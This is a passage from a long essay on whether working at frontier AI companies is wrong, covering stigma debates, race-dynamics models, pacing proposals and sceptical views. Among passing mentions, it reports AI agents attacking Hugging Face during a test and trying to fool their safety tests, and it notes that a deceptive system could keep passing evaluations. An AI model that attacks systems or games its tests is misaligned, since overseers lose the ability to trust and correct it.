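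*Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"* says that if OpenAI shut down, some other company or country would destroy the world instead. If closing a whole company wouldn't help, one engineer's resignation won't either, except by adding to the pressure for a worldwide halt. On this view, people should refuse because the work is wrong, and they shouldn't expect refusal alone to save anyone.

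### Should people condemn AI workers?

If the work is wrong, it may seem that people should think less of those who do it. The argument over this has been especially bitter within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, because many of its members have taken jobs at AI companies.

Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, once helped give out grants for AI safety. According to the newsletter's *Book Review*, he asked MIRI why he should fund it over its rivals, and it answered "moral clarity". Supporters of stigma want the same clarity about individuals. They argue that people who say an industry may kill everyone's children won't sound sincere if they treat its staff as respectable friends. They also think that years of polite persuasion have failed, and that shame is one of the few things that might compete with the industry's salaries.

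The pseudonymous Eevee (2023), in *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*, took the other side after hearing someone at a party tease a friend for selling out. Eevee defended people in safety jobs, arguing that outsiders seldom know why someone took a job, that unwanted advice rarely persuades anyone, and that nobody knows which approach to safety will work. Eevee thought it was fine to tell safety researchers that their plan would fail, but not that they weren't serious about safety.

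Most of the replies were critical. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that he knew of no career as harmful as cutting-edge capabilities research. He didn't want people who did it to be members of the movement in good standing unless they had a very good reason. He also thought companies could attract idealists by labeling ordinary product work as safety work. Another reader said that nobody waits for permission to tell a friend not to drive drunk. A third brought up FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder gave to the movement's causes and stole from his customers. This reader thought it might have been very valuable if people had confronted FTX's staff with their suspicions.

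The one first-hand report came from Søren Elverlin, who had met an Anthropic developer at a party. The developer was working on capabilities and put the chance of doom at 50%, but when Elverlin politely asked about safety, he didn't seem to have given it much thought. This is only one conversation, and the developer might remember it differently. Still, politely asking someone about safety is not persecution, and it is a good way to find out whether they have thought about the danger.

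Calling someone evil goes further than calling their work harmful. The accusation is hard to take back if it is wrong, and it gives the other person little reason to keep talking. Cotton-Barratt objected on similar grounds to Elmore's description of staff as henchmen in a supervillain's project. He thought the description might help people notice things they had overlooked, but he did not think it was the deep truth about their situation.

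There is also some danger of violence. The podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi mentions a Molotov cocktail thrown at Altman's house and shots fired at the home of a politician who backed a data centre. She links these attacks to wider anger at corporate elites, and it would be unfair to blame the attacks on people who argue about careers. But they are a reason to be careful about telling the public that particular people are out to kill their children.

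Neither side has much evidence about whether stigma would slow AI development. Stigma would probably work best on staff who already care what safety advocates think of them, and many of those people work on safety teams. Someone who thinks AI risk is nonsense can ignore it and keep training models.

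## The case for changing the rules instead of relying on individuals

Some people think the argument about whether to join AI companies puts too much weight on character, because competition mostly decides how careful those companies are. If kinder and more cautious people replaced a company's whole staff tomorrow, they would still have the same rivals, investors and bills, and would still have to choose between testing more and keeping customers. Most of them would probably choose much as the old staff did. A rule that every company has to follow would help.

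Drug companies, like AI companies, gain a lot by selling first, and their chemists are presumably no more virtuous than programmers. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who then worked at OpenAI, asked why drug companies don't compete by skimping on safety. They thought the most likely reason was that regulators, courts and customers make these companies pay for unsafe products. They expected all of these pressures to be weaker in AI. Customers and regulators both have trouble judging how safe a complex model is. Much of the harm can fall on people who never bought the product. And no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent one.

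### The staff who asked for a way to slow down

People inside the companies made this case themselves in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026). "Pacing" means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance. The signers wrote that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said society might need more time, but no company or country could easily slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure" from rivals. They therefore wanted the US government to back international work on the tools for pacing, though they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

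Many of the signers were taking part in the race they described. They included Amodei and four other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Among the big companies, only xAI was conspicuously missing, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026). He also cites a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with the number of staff on LinkedIn. By that count, 546 people had signed at Anthropic (9.8% of staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%), and 199 at Google and its DeepMind division (1.9%). These are small minorities, but the LinkedIn figures are rough, and well-known researchers were much more likely to sign than the average employee. People who didn't sign may have disagreed, or may just have been busy.

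Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement within about a day. Anthropic said its own research on AI systems improving themselves pointed to the same need. OpenAI wrote that AI might at some point speed up so much that the world would have to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. That makes the statement look less like a staff rebellion, and it probably means the statement doesn't demand much of OpenAI.

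One of Mowshowitz's readers similarly argued that open letters from staff work when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's employees got Altman back after the board fired him. This letter, the reader said, was trying to move the US government, which was unwilling to share decisions about a key military technology. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that policymakers find such letters very useful, because they know they don't understand the subject and a credible public signal makes it easier for them to defend acting.

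Nate Soares of MIRI went through the statement clause by clause and called it "softpedaling". It opens by saying that AI could help create a much better future but that this "is not guaranteed". Soares thought this was an odd way to describe a field whose experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once. He also disliked the phrase "to realize AI's potential", since that potential includes wiping people out, and he doubted that "security measures" would hold back self-improving machines. He was glad the statement existed, but he would have asked for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

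Mowshowitz agreed that Soares's clause was better but thought the word "stop" would have put off many signers. He seems to be right, because the signers wanted quite different things. In Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), Drake Thomas of Anthropic puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who also signed, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. The signatures are good evidence that many insiders want the means to slow down, but very little evidence of when they think those means should be used.

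Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, but that "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

### The prisoner's dilemma

People in the industry often describe this predicament as a prisoner's dilemma. In the original story, the police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does. So both inform, and both spend longer in prison than if both had kept quiet.

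Suppose two AI companies can each be careful or hurry. If its rival is careful, a company gains by hurrying, because it wins the market. If its rival hurries, the company should hurry too, because being careful would lose it the market without making the world much safer. So both hurry, though both would have preferred that both were careful. Good intentions don't prevent this unless each company can trust the other to be careful.

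*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a version of this problem for countries. In the model, a country's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by the strength of the rivalry. A country that pauses falls behind, so each cuts its safety work to the minimum. But this conclusion is more or less built into the formula, which leaves out catastrophe and so gives neither country a selfish reason to slow down.

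In August 2026 the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving denied that the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma. He thought AI had become so dangerous that it was not rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier company. He argued that if one person or company stopped, others would find it easier to stop too. The policy writer Samuel Hammond thought the companies did feel locked into the dilemma, mainly with each other and less so with China. Mowshowitz, who quoted both, wasn't ready to agree with Irving but said he was much less confident than he had been two weeks earlier.

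Irving's argument depends on the size of the danger. Winning a market is worth little to a company that expects the product to kill its customers, shareholders and staff. The prisoner's dilemma is probably a fair description if the risk is 1%, but if it is 50%, a company that hurries is harming itself whatever its rival does.

### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a *capability*, meaning how good it is at building AI, and chooses a *safety level* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is *s*, its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

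Every team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity*. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know each other's capability and that the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake only by going below *s* − *D*. It would then win and succeed safely with a probability of just under *s* − *D*, and that is also what the gamble is worth to it. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). So the follower gains by cutting corners when

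*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader can therefore stay in front with a safety level of at most *D*/*e* (or 1, if *D*/*e* is above 1). If it is any more careful, the follower will overtake it, and it will have to drop some precautions to get back in front.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and *e* = 1, it can keep a safety level of only 0.2 without being overtaken, so the chance of disaster is 0.8. With *e* = 0.4, it can keep a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to 0.5. The follower gains nothing by overtaking a leader at 0.5. It would have to lower its own safety to 0.3, which would make winning worth 0.3 to it, and letting the leader win is worth the same (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3). The follower loses the race in both examples, but by being close behind it makes the winner less safe.

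No team in this model is greedy or reckless, and none considers any outcome worse than a disaster. A team can have high enmity (*e*) without malice if it sincerely believes its rival would misuse powerful AI. Such distrust helped lead to the founding of more than one of today's frontier AI companies. All the teams in the paper share the same enmity, but only the follower's enters the calculation above. If the leader lost all its enmity, its safety level would therefore stay the same, which is roughly what people mean when they say that competition sets the level of care.

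The same numbers also give some support to people who refuse to take part, although the paper doesn't discuss this. With *e* = 0.4, racing is worth 0.5 to the leader. If the leader could quit publicly and for good, the follower would have nobody left to race and could take every precaution. That would be worth 0.6 to the former leader, so it would do better to quit even by its own standards. This works only if the follower believes the leader has quit for good and no third team is close behind, and in 2026 several other teams were close behind.

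The paper's results depend a good deal on how many teams there are and what they know. The table uses the paper's formulas, with enmity set to 1 and capabilities spread evenly over a range of 2, twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
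| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because the leader is likely to have someone close behind. But if each team knows only its own capability, and skill matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams make disaster less likely, because the winner will probably be skilled enough not to need to cut corners.

The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Their model was always safest when teams did not know where they stood. Such a team may be far ahead or hopelessly behind, and in either case it would gain nothing by taking risks, whereas a team that knows a rival is just behind has a good reason to take them. But when the teams were less hostile and skill mattered little, it could be safer for each team to know every team's position than to know only its own. This matters for policy because most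 plans for pacing would give companies more information about one another.

### The unilateralist's curse

Racing teams want different things, but *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that a group can do harm even when everyone in it wants only what is best for the world. This can happen when any member can act without the others' agreement and the members disagree about whether the act would do good.

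Suppose that an act has a true value of −1, so it would do harm. Nobody knows this. Each person makes an estimate, which equals the true value plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. One person gets it wrong when the error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. That person gets it right 84% of the time, so the chance that all of *N* people get it right is 0.84<sup>*N*</sup>, and the chance that at least one acts is

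1 − 0.84<sup>*N*</sup>.

The chance that at least one person goes ahead is 58% with five people and 82% with ten. It rises even though nobody has become more foolish or selfish, because the group does whatever its most optimistic member thinks is worth doing.

One of the paper's examples is clearly relevant to AI. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off an enormously powerful explosion, and he decided to tell no one. When the war broke out he changed his mind, because he thought the Germans were likely to build a bomb. He told his colleagues, which started Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. He meant well throughout, and he was persuaded by the argument that someone else would build the bomb.

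The model fits the release of an AI system's weights (the numbers that make it work) quite well. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company can't get them back. As with the biology AI system that Hendrycks and colleagues imagined, it takes only one willing company for a release to happen.

The model fits the founding of a company less well, because it assumes that an act has the same value whoever does it. Founders usually think that AI will be safer if *they* build it, but they can be wrong about that too. If ten groups each consider starting a careful AI company, the ones that go ahead will tend to be those that most overestimate how careful they would be.

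The percentages are also correct only if people make their mistakes independently. AI researchers read the same papers and socialize with each other, so their errors are probably similar. If all ten made exactly the same error, the chance of a wrong decision would be 16% again.

The curse can also stop a group from doing something good. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where one permanent member can veto what the others want. If a pause in AI development had a true value of +1 and five companies all had to agree to it, then with the same errors as before, there would be a 58% chance that at least one would sincerely judge the pause harmful and refuse. Such a pause could fail even if well-meaning people ran every company, which is a good argument for a law that doesn't require unanimous consent.

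The paper's remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone for the common good make themselves less likely to do so. They can share and discuss their evidence. If that fails, each can estimate the act's value assuming she is the most optimistic person in the group, since her decision makes a difference only in that case. In one simple version of the model, each of two people should act only if her estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. They can also leave the decision to a law, an institution or a majority vote. Even letting the tallest person decide would work fairly well, because the tallest person is no more likely than anyone else to be an optimist.

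Scientists have done something like this before. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its dangers. The moratorium held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California produced guidelines for resuming the work. AI companies would find this harder because they have far more money at stake.

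The paper discusses an awkward case for its principle. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most people with access to those documents would probably have voted against leaking them. The paper suggests that the imaginary vote could include outsiders, and many outsiders would have wanted to know. It also points out that people who think a project is a bad idea may never acquire the means to carry it out, so a vote among those who have the means leaves out many opponents. For example, a vote among frontier AI companies on whether to build superintelligence would exclude nearly everyone who had refused to work for one.

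### What a single race leaves out

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses a safety level once, and then one team wins. Real companies release models every few months and respond to what their rivals do. If one company breaks a promise to the others, they can refuse to cooperate with it later, which gives each company a selfish reason to keep its word.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate: they trust each other, they all gain a lot if everyone cooperates, they all lose a lot if nobody does, a company that cooperates alone doesn't lose too much, and one that cheats doesn't gain too much. An AI catastrophe would be about as large a shared loss as possible, but trust is scarcer, and a company that secretly automated its research might gain a great deal. Askell and colleagues also warned that very rapid progress, the kind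 the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* fear, could make AI development more like a single race than a series of them, and so weaken the reasons to cooperate.

They also doubted the assumption in many of these models that the first company to finish wins the most. A company that comes second can learn from the leader's mistakes and save on research. They warned that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling.

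Reputation can even make competition good for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, which build products on it. The competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, but the supplier can still invest too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit of its own safety work. However, the paper is about harms such as toxic answers and misinformation, which customers can notice and avoid next time, and they might not get that chance after a catastrophe.

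Liability would also change companies' incentives. If OpenAI had to pay for everything its agents did to Hugging Face, it would have a financial reason to run its monitors during tests. But the worst outcomes are again the exception, because the damages could exceed what the company is able to pay, and the people harmed might not be alive to sue.

People also differ in how they respond to the same incentives. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game in which two companies choose in each round between safe development, which moves them forward by 1, and unsafe development, which moves them forward by 1.5. Unsafe development always earns more in the round itself, but a company that takes too many risks may lose everything it has earned at the end of the game. Human players varied more in how they raced than AI models did. This counts against the idea that a race makes everyone behave alike,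 although playing a game is different from running a company with billions in debts.

### When slowing down becomes the selfish choice

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds time and danger to the race. Two companies that care only about profit can each speed up, slow down or pause whenever they like. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. When the more advanced company gets ahead of what is known to be safe, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

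If the risk is low, the two companies race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, because each company would rather slow down even if the other didn't. In between, racing and slowing down are both stable. The companies will race if each expects the other to race, but the same two could slow down if they expected that instead.

This more or less settles the disagreement between Irving and Hammond, or at least shows that it depends on the size of the risk to the companies themselves. Hammond is right if that risk is small, and Irving is right if it is large. In between, much depends on what company leaders expect of each other, so a public promise or a trusted chief executive might matter. Good motives also help directly. Fudenberg and Koh note that slowing down would be easier to sustain if the companies also cared about harm to the rest of society, which is a real problem for the view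 that better people would make no difference.

They also found that slowing down is harder to sustain when companies can hide their newest models for a while, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing about rivals' progress can increase the danger, but they studied a single race, where a team that learns a rival is close has a reason to cut corners. In a long race, that knowledge lets a company catch a rival that breaks an agreement, so anyone who wants the companies to keep an agreement has good reason to want inspectors.

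Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to estimate how much a rule could slow AI development. In his model, three companies decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe would destroy what all three have built, but each counts only its own loss. If they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under the common rule that would suit the three companies best, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4%. That rule takes no account of losses to anyone else, so the companies would vote for it out of self-interest if the vote were binding.

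Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the model to reproduce them, so these figures are not forecasts. The benefit of going slower comes largely from his assumption that safety knowledge keeps building up. If researchers learned nothing useful in the extra months, the delay would not reduce the danger.

Gan finds that if a single company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the total risk falls much less than it would under a common rule. Even this partial slowdown is better than the usual prediction that rivals will simply take the careful company's place, but he cautions that it depends on how the prize is divided.

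He also tested a rule making every company devote 25% of its computing power to safety research. It lowered the risk from 75% to about 54%, a much smaller reduction than limiting speed achieved. The companies would slow to the agreed pace if each immediately published every capability discovery, because nobody could get ahead. In practice companies publish late and keep some findings secret, and foreign rivals can read whatever they do publish. Publishing everything would also bring back the unilateralist's curse by giving dangerous discoveries to anyone who wanted to misuse them.

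All these models simplify the politics. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the race as one between two equal players, such as the United States and China, but acknowledges that the real race may involve more countries and private companies. A rule that binds three American companies leaves Chinese companies free to keep racing.

### Who would set the pace

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) turned the staff's request into a three-step plan. First, independent auditors with employee-like access, which Amodei proposed again in November, would check whether each frontier company kept its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help where the law prevented such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic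 committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

He thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 researchers could learn much more from them, and he believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Altman and Elon Musk soon backed his call to slow down (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*).

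Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial incentives drive the race but didn't want Amodei in charge of slowing it. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning at the time and preparing to sell shares. The leading company has the most to gain from a rule that keeps everyone in place. Karpf granted that Amodei's concern might be genuine. But anyone who believes that incentives matter more than character has to consider Amodei's incentives too.

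Competition law is another obstacle. Governments generally forbid rivals to agree on how much to produce, because such agreements usually harm customers, and an agreement to release models more slowly could look much the same from outside. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends that the companies work together on safety research, and cites the warning in OpenAI's charter about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Hammond suggested a narrow exemption that would let an industry body share safety practices, pay for independent checks and enforce coordinated delays.

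The government's first answer was much weaker. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a White House accord on superintelligence. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed. Its audits may catch some dangerous mistakes, but in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by going faster.

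## The case that the charge is mistaken

People who reject the charge disagree about why. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his part in inventing modern AI, thinks the fear of extinction is wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped spread that fear, still takes it seriously but now argues that superintelligence could be worth even a large risk. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think AI companies already do serious harm, and that talk of saving humanity helps them avoid answering for it. Only LeCun's and Bostrom's views offer much reassurance to someone who works at a frontier company.

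### Is AI a normal technology?

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls extinction fears "extremely destructive", according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). In November 2025 he said that language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, would never lead to superintelligence. Four months later his start-up raised $1.03 billion to build a different kind of AI, as RoboRhythms' *Yann LeCun Raised $1B Saying the AI Industry Got It Wrong* reports. If he is right, training larger language models does not bring catastrophe closer, and the people who do it have no special reason to stop. But if his own approach works, the safety concerns apply to his company instead.

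In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Newport (2026) also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic can't build superintelligence and are "many, many key technical innovations away" from it. As his title makes clear, he doesn't think this excuses them for trying.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two Princeton computer scientists, give a more detailed version of the sceptical view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it. They treat inventing an AI method, building products that use it and deciding to adopt those products as separate steps, each with its own limit on how fast it can go. Adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to make each version safe enough for the road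 before they could learn from it. One tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that most of AI's risks, like its benefits, come from how people use it. They expect people to stay in control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They favour resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand harm and recover, and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. On this view, a researcher has the same duties as any good engineer, such as testing honestly and not overselling the product, and much of the responsibility for accidents falls on whoever deploys an unreliable system, for example in a hospital.

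The AI Futures Project replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the most careful ones. It pointed out that 76% of doctors in one study were using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions while hospitals still had no good AI tool for sepsis. The group also thinks the most important early users are the AI companies themselves, which can use a new model for research straight away. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the automation of AI research to increase gradually. The group agrees, but argues that a gradual increase can still be dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

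Events in 2026 have challenged the view that AI is a normal technology. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had used those versions of the models, so the harm came from development rather than use. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that both companies recovered and improved their security, which is what resilience means. But the companies could recover only because the damage was small.

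The evidence about AI research is more serious. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that help from AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) is wary of this estimate, noting that Anthropic commissioned the report, removed the most useful evidence from the public version, and was about to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. These are good reasons to want more of the evidence made public, but they don't show that the estimate is wrong.

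The AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, partly because of METR's finding, according to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026). This forecast relies heavily on that finding, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but he also gives a reason for caution about the speed. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

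Narayanan (2026) allows that AI may stop being normal. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he told a machine-learning conference in July that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for instance because AI starts improving itself. He takes that possibility seriously, though he isn't "particularly losing sleep over it". This is reasonable for a professor, but it doesn't help someone whose job is to automate AI research, because the reassurance stops applying if the work succeeds. Anthropic itself writes in *When AI builds itself* that full self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control.

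A researcher who doubts that AI will ever rebel can also have reason to worry. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks many people wrongly dismiss the whole danger because they find a rogue AI implausible. He is more worried about the power that an obedient superintelligence would give people, including people who want to make new weapons.

Being fairly sure that the sceptics are right isn't enough, either. Suppose a researcher is 90% confident that there is no danger, but would put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if the sceptics are wrong. That leaves a 1% chance overall, the same as the risk in Häggström's taxi.

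### The cost of waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) accepts that AI could kill everyone. But about 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might cure nearly everything that kills them, including old age. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette.

His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person alive today has 40 years left. With it, everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and could expect to live roughly 1,400 more years. If a launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it lengthens the average life when

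(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33%.

Most people who want to slow AI down would accept a safe version eventually, so the more useful question is how long to wait. Waiting gives safety researchers time to lower the risk, but people die in the meantime. Let *p* be the risk of extinction at launch, and let *r* be the rate at which research lowers it. Let *d* be each person's yearly chance of dying before the launch (1/40) and *a* the chance after a successful one (1/1,400). Another year of waiting lowers the risk of extinction by about *rp* and gives each person one more ordinary year, worth *a* of a 1,400-year life. It costs *d*(1 − *p*), the chance of dying that year and missing a launch that would have gone well. The best time to launch is when the gain has fallen to the level of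 the cost:

*rp* + *a* = *d*(1 − *p*), so *p* = (*d* − *a*)/(*d* + *r*).

In the model, if research cuts the risk by 10% a year (*r* ≈ 0.105), it is best to launch as soon as the chance of killing everyone is down to about 19%. If research halves the risk each year, the threshold is about 3%.

The results depend heavily on the assumptions. The table gives Bostrom's best waiting times when an immediate launch would carry a 50% risk of extinction.

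| Yearly cut in risk | All future years count equally | Future years discounted by 3% a year | Discounted, but life is twice as good afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | 29 years | Launch now |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |

Discounting matters so much because nearly all the benefit lies centuries away. At 3% a year, a 1,400-year life is worth about 33 years today and a 40-year life about 18, so the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 44%.

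The model also exaggerates the cost of a short wait. It gives everyone a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, but 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year, which is less than 1% of the people alive. With that death rate in the formula, the model would wait until the risk was about 6%, not 19%, at least for waits of a few years. (Over a longer wait, the people alive today would get older and die faster.)

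Bostrom recommends reaching human-level AI quickly and then pausing before releasing it widely ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the real system, so a pause of months or a few years would achieve the most then. An earlier pause could shift the work to less careful countries or to the military, or become a permanent ban.

On this view, a researcher who delays superintelligence shares some responsibility for the people who die waiting for it, much like someone who holds up a cure. But the researcher must also be ready to stop near the end, when commercial pressure to release will probably be strongest. Bostrom himself notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, which leaves it little time to pause alone.

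The case depends heavily on counting only people who are already alive. Bostrom acknowledges this, and adds that his results don't by themselves support any particular policy. If future generations count too, the conclusion can reverse. In 2003 he showed that even a very long delay could then be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised to find that risks of even a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and thought selfish people should accept more because everyone alive today will die anyway, while humanity might not.

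The paper infuriated Häggström, who objected in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. He also thinks most people would find it crazy to be offered a thousand-year life in return for even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse. He is guessing about most people, but his objection identifies a real weakness in the comparison with surgery, because a surgeon asks the patient and a failed operation doesn't kill everyone else.

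Bostrom's argument for a late pause also relies on safety tests. In one version of his model, a system with a 20% risk of catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time, so repeated testing gradually exposes dangerous systems. But a system that could fool its tests, as Häggström fears and as OpenAI's agents tried to do, would keep passing. The pause would then make people more confident but not much safer.

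### Who benefits from the warnings?

LeCun also sees the warnings as marketing. "Don't listen to CEOs," he said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2026). O'Sullivan (2025) similarly argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it.

This may explain some of what chief executives say, but it doesn't explain the people who resigned. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists several. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risk. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". After Coxon's warning in September 2026, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. Such reactions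 are bad for AI companies' business, so marketing is a poor explanation for the warnings.

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views and Leike's very similar one had 6.1 million, but the larger audience doesn't make Coxon's post better evidence. Lichtenberg suggests that people may have come to believe the warning partly because they kept seeing it, which can happen whether or not a claim is true. LeCun has an interest too, since his investors are betting that the leading companies have chosen the wrong technology. The size of the risk has to be judged on the evidence, whoever is speaking. The marketing charge does give researchers a duty not to exaggerate what a model can do or what it might destroy.

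A related accusation is regulatory capture, which happens when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them and use those rules against competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture by spreading fear. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill, and a limit on speed would give the leading company an advantage, so the suspicion isn't absurd. But the power to block releases that Amodei proposed would apply to his own models too. And if the companies hoped to frighten the government into strict rules, they got only a voluntary accord in September 2026. Researchers who want to answer Sacks can support rules that put their own employer at a disadvantage.

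Other critics think fear of extinction draws attention away from harms such as biased software, deepfakes and invasions of privacy. Häggström (2024) recounts in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the industry, called this fear "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". He replies that the amount of attention needn't be fixed, because worrying about one danger from AI can make people more interested in the others.

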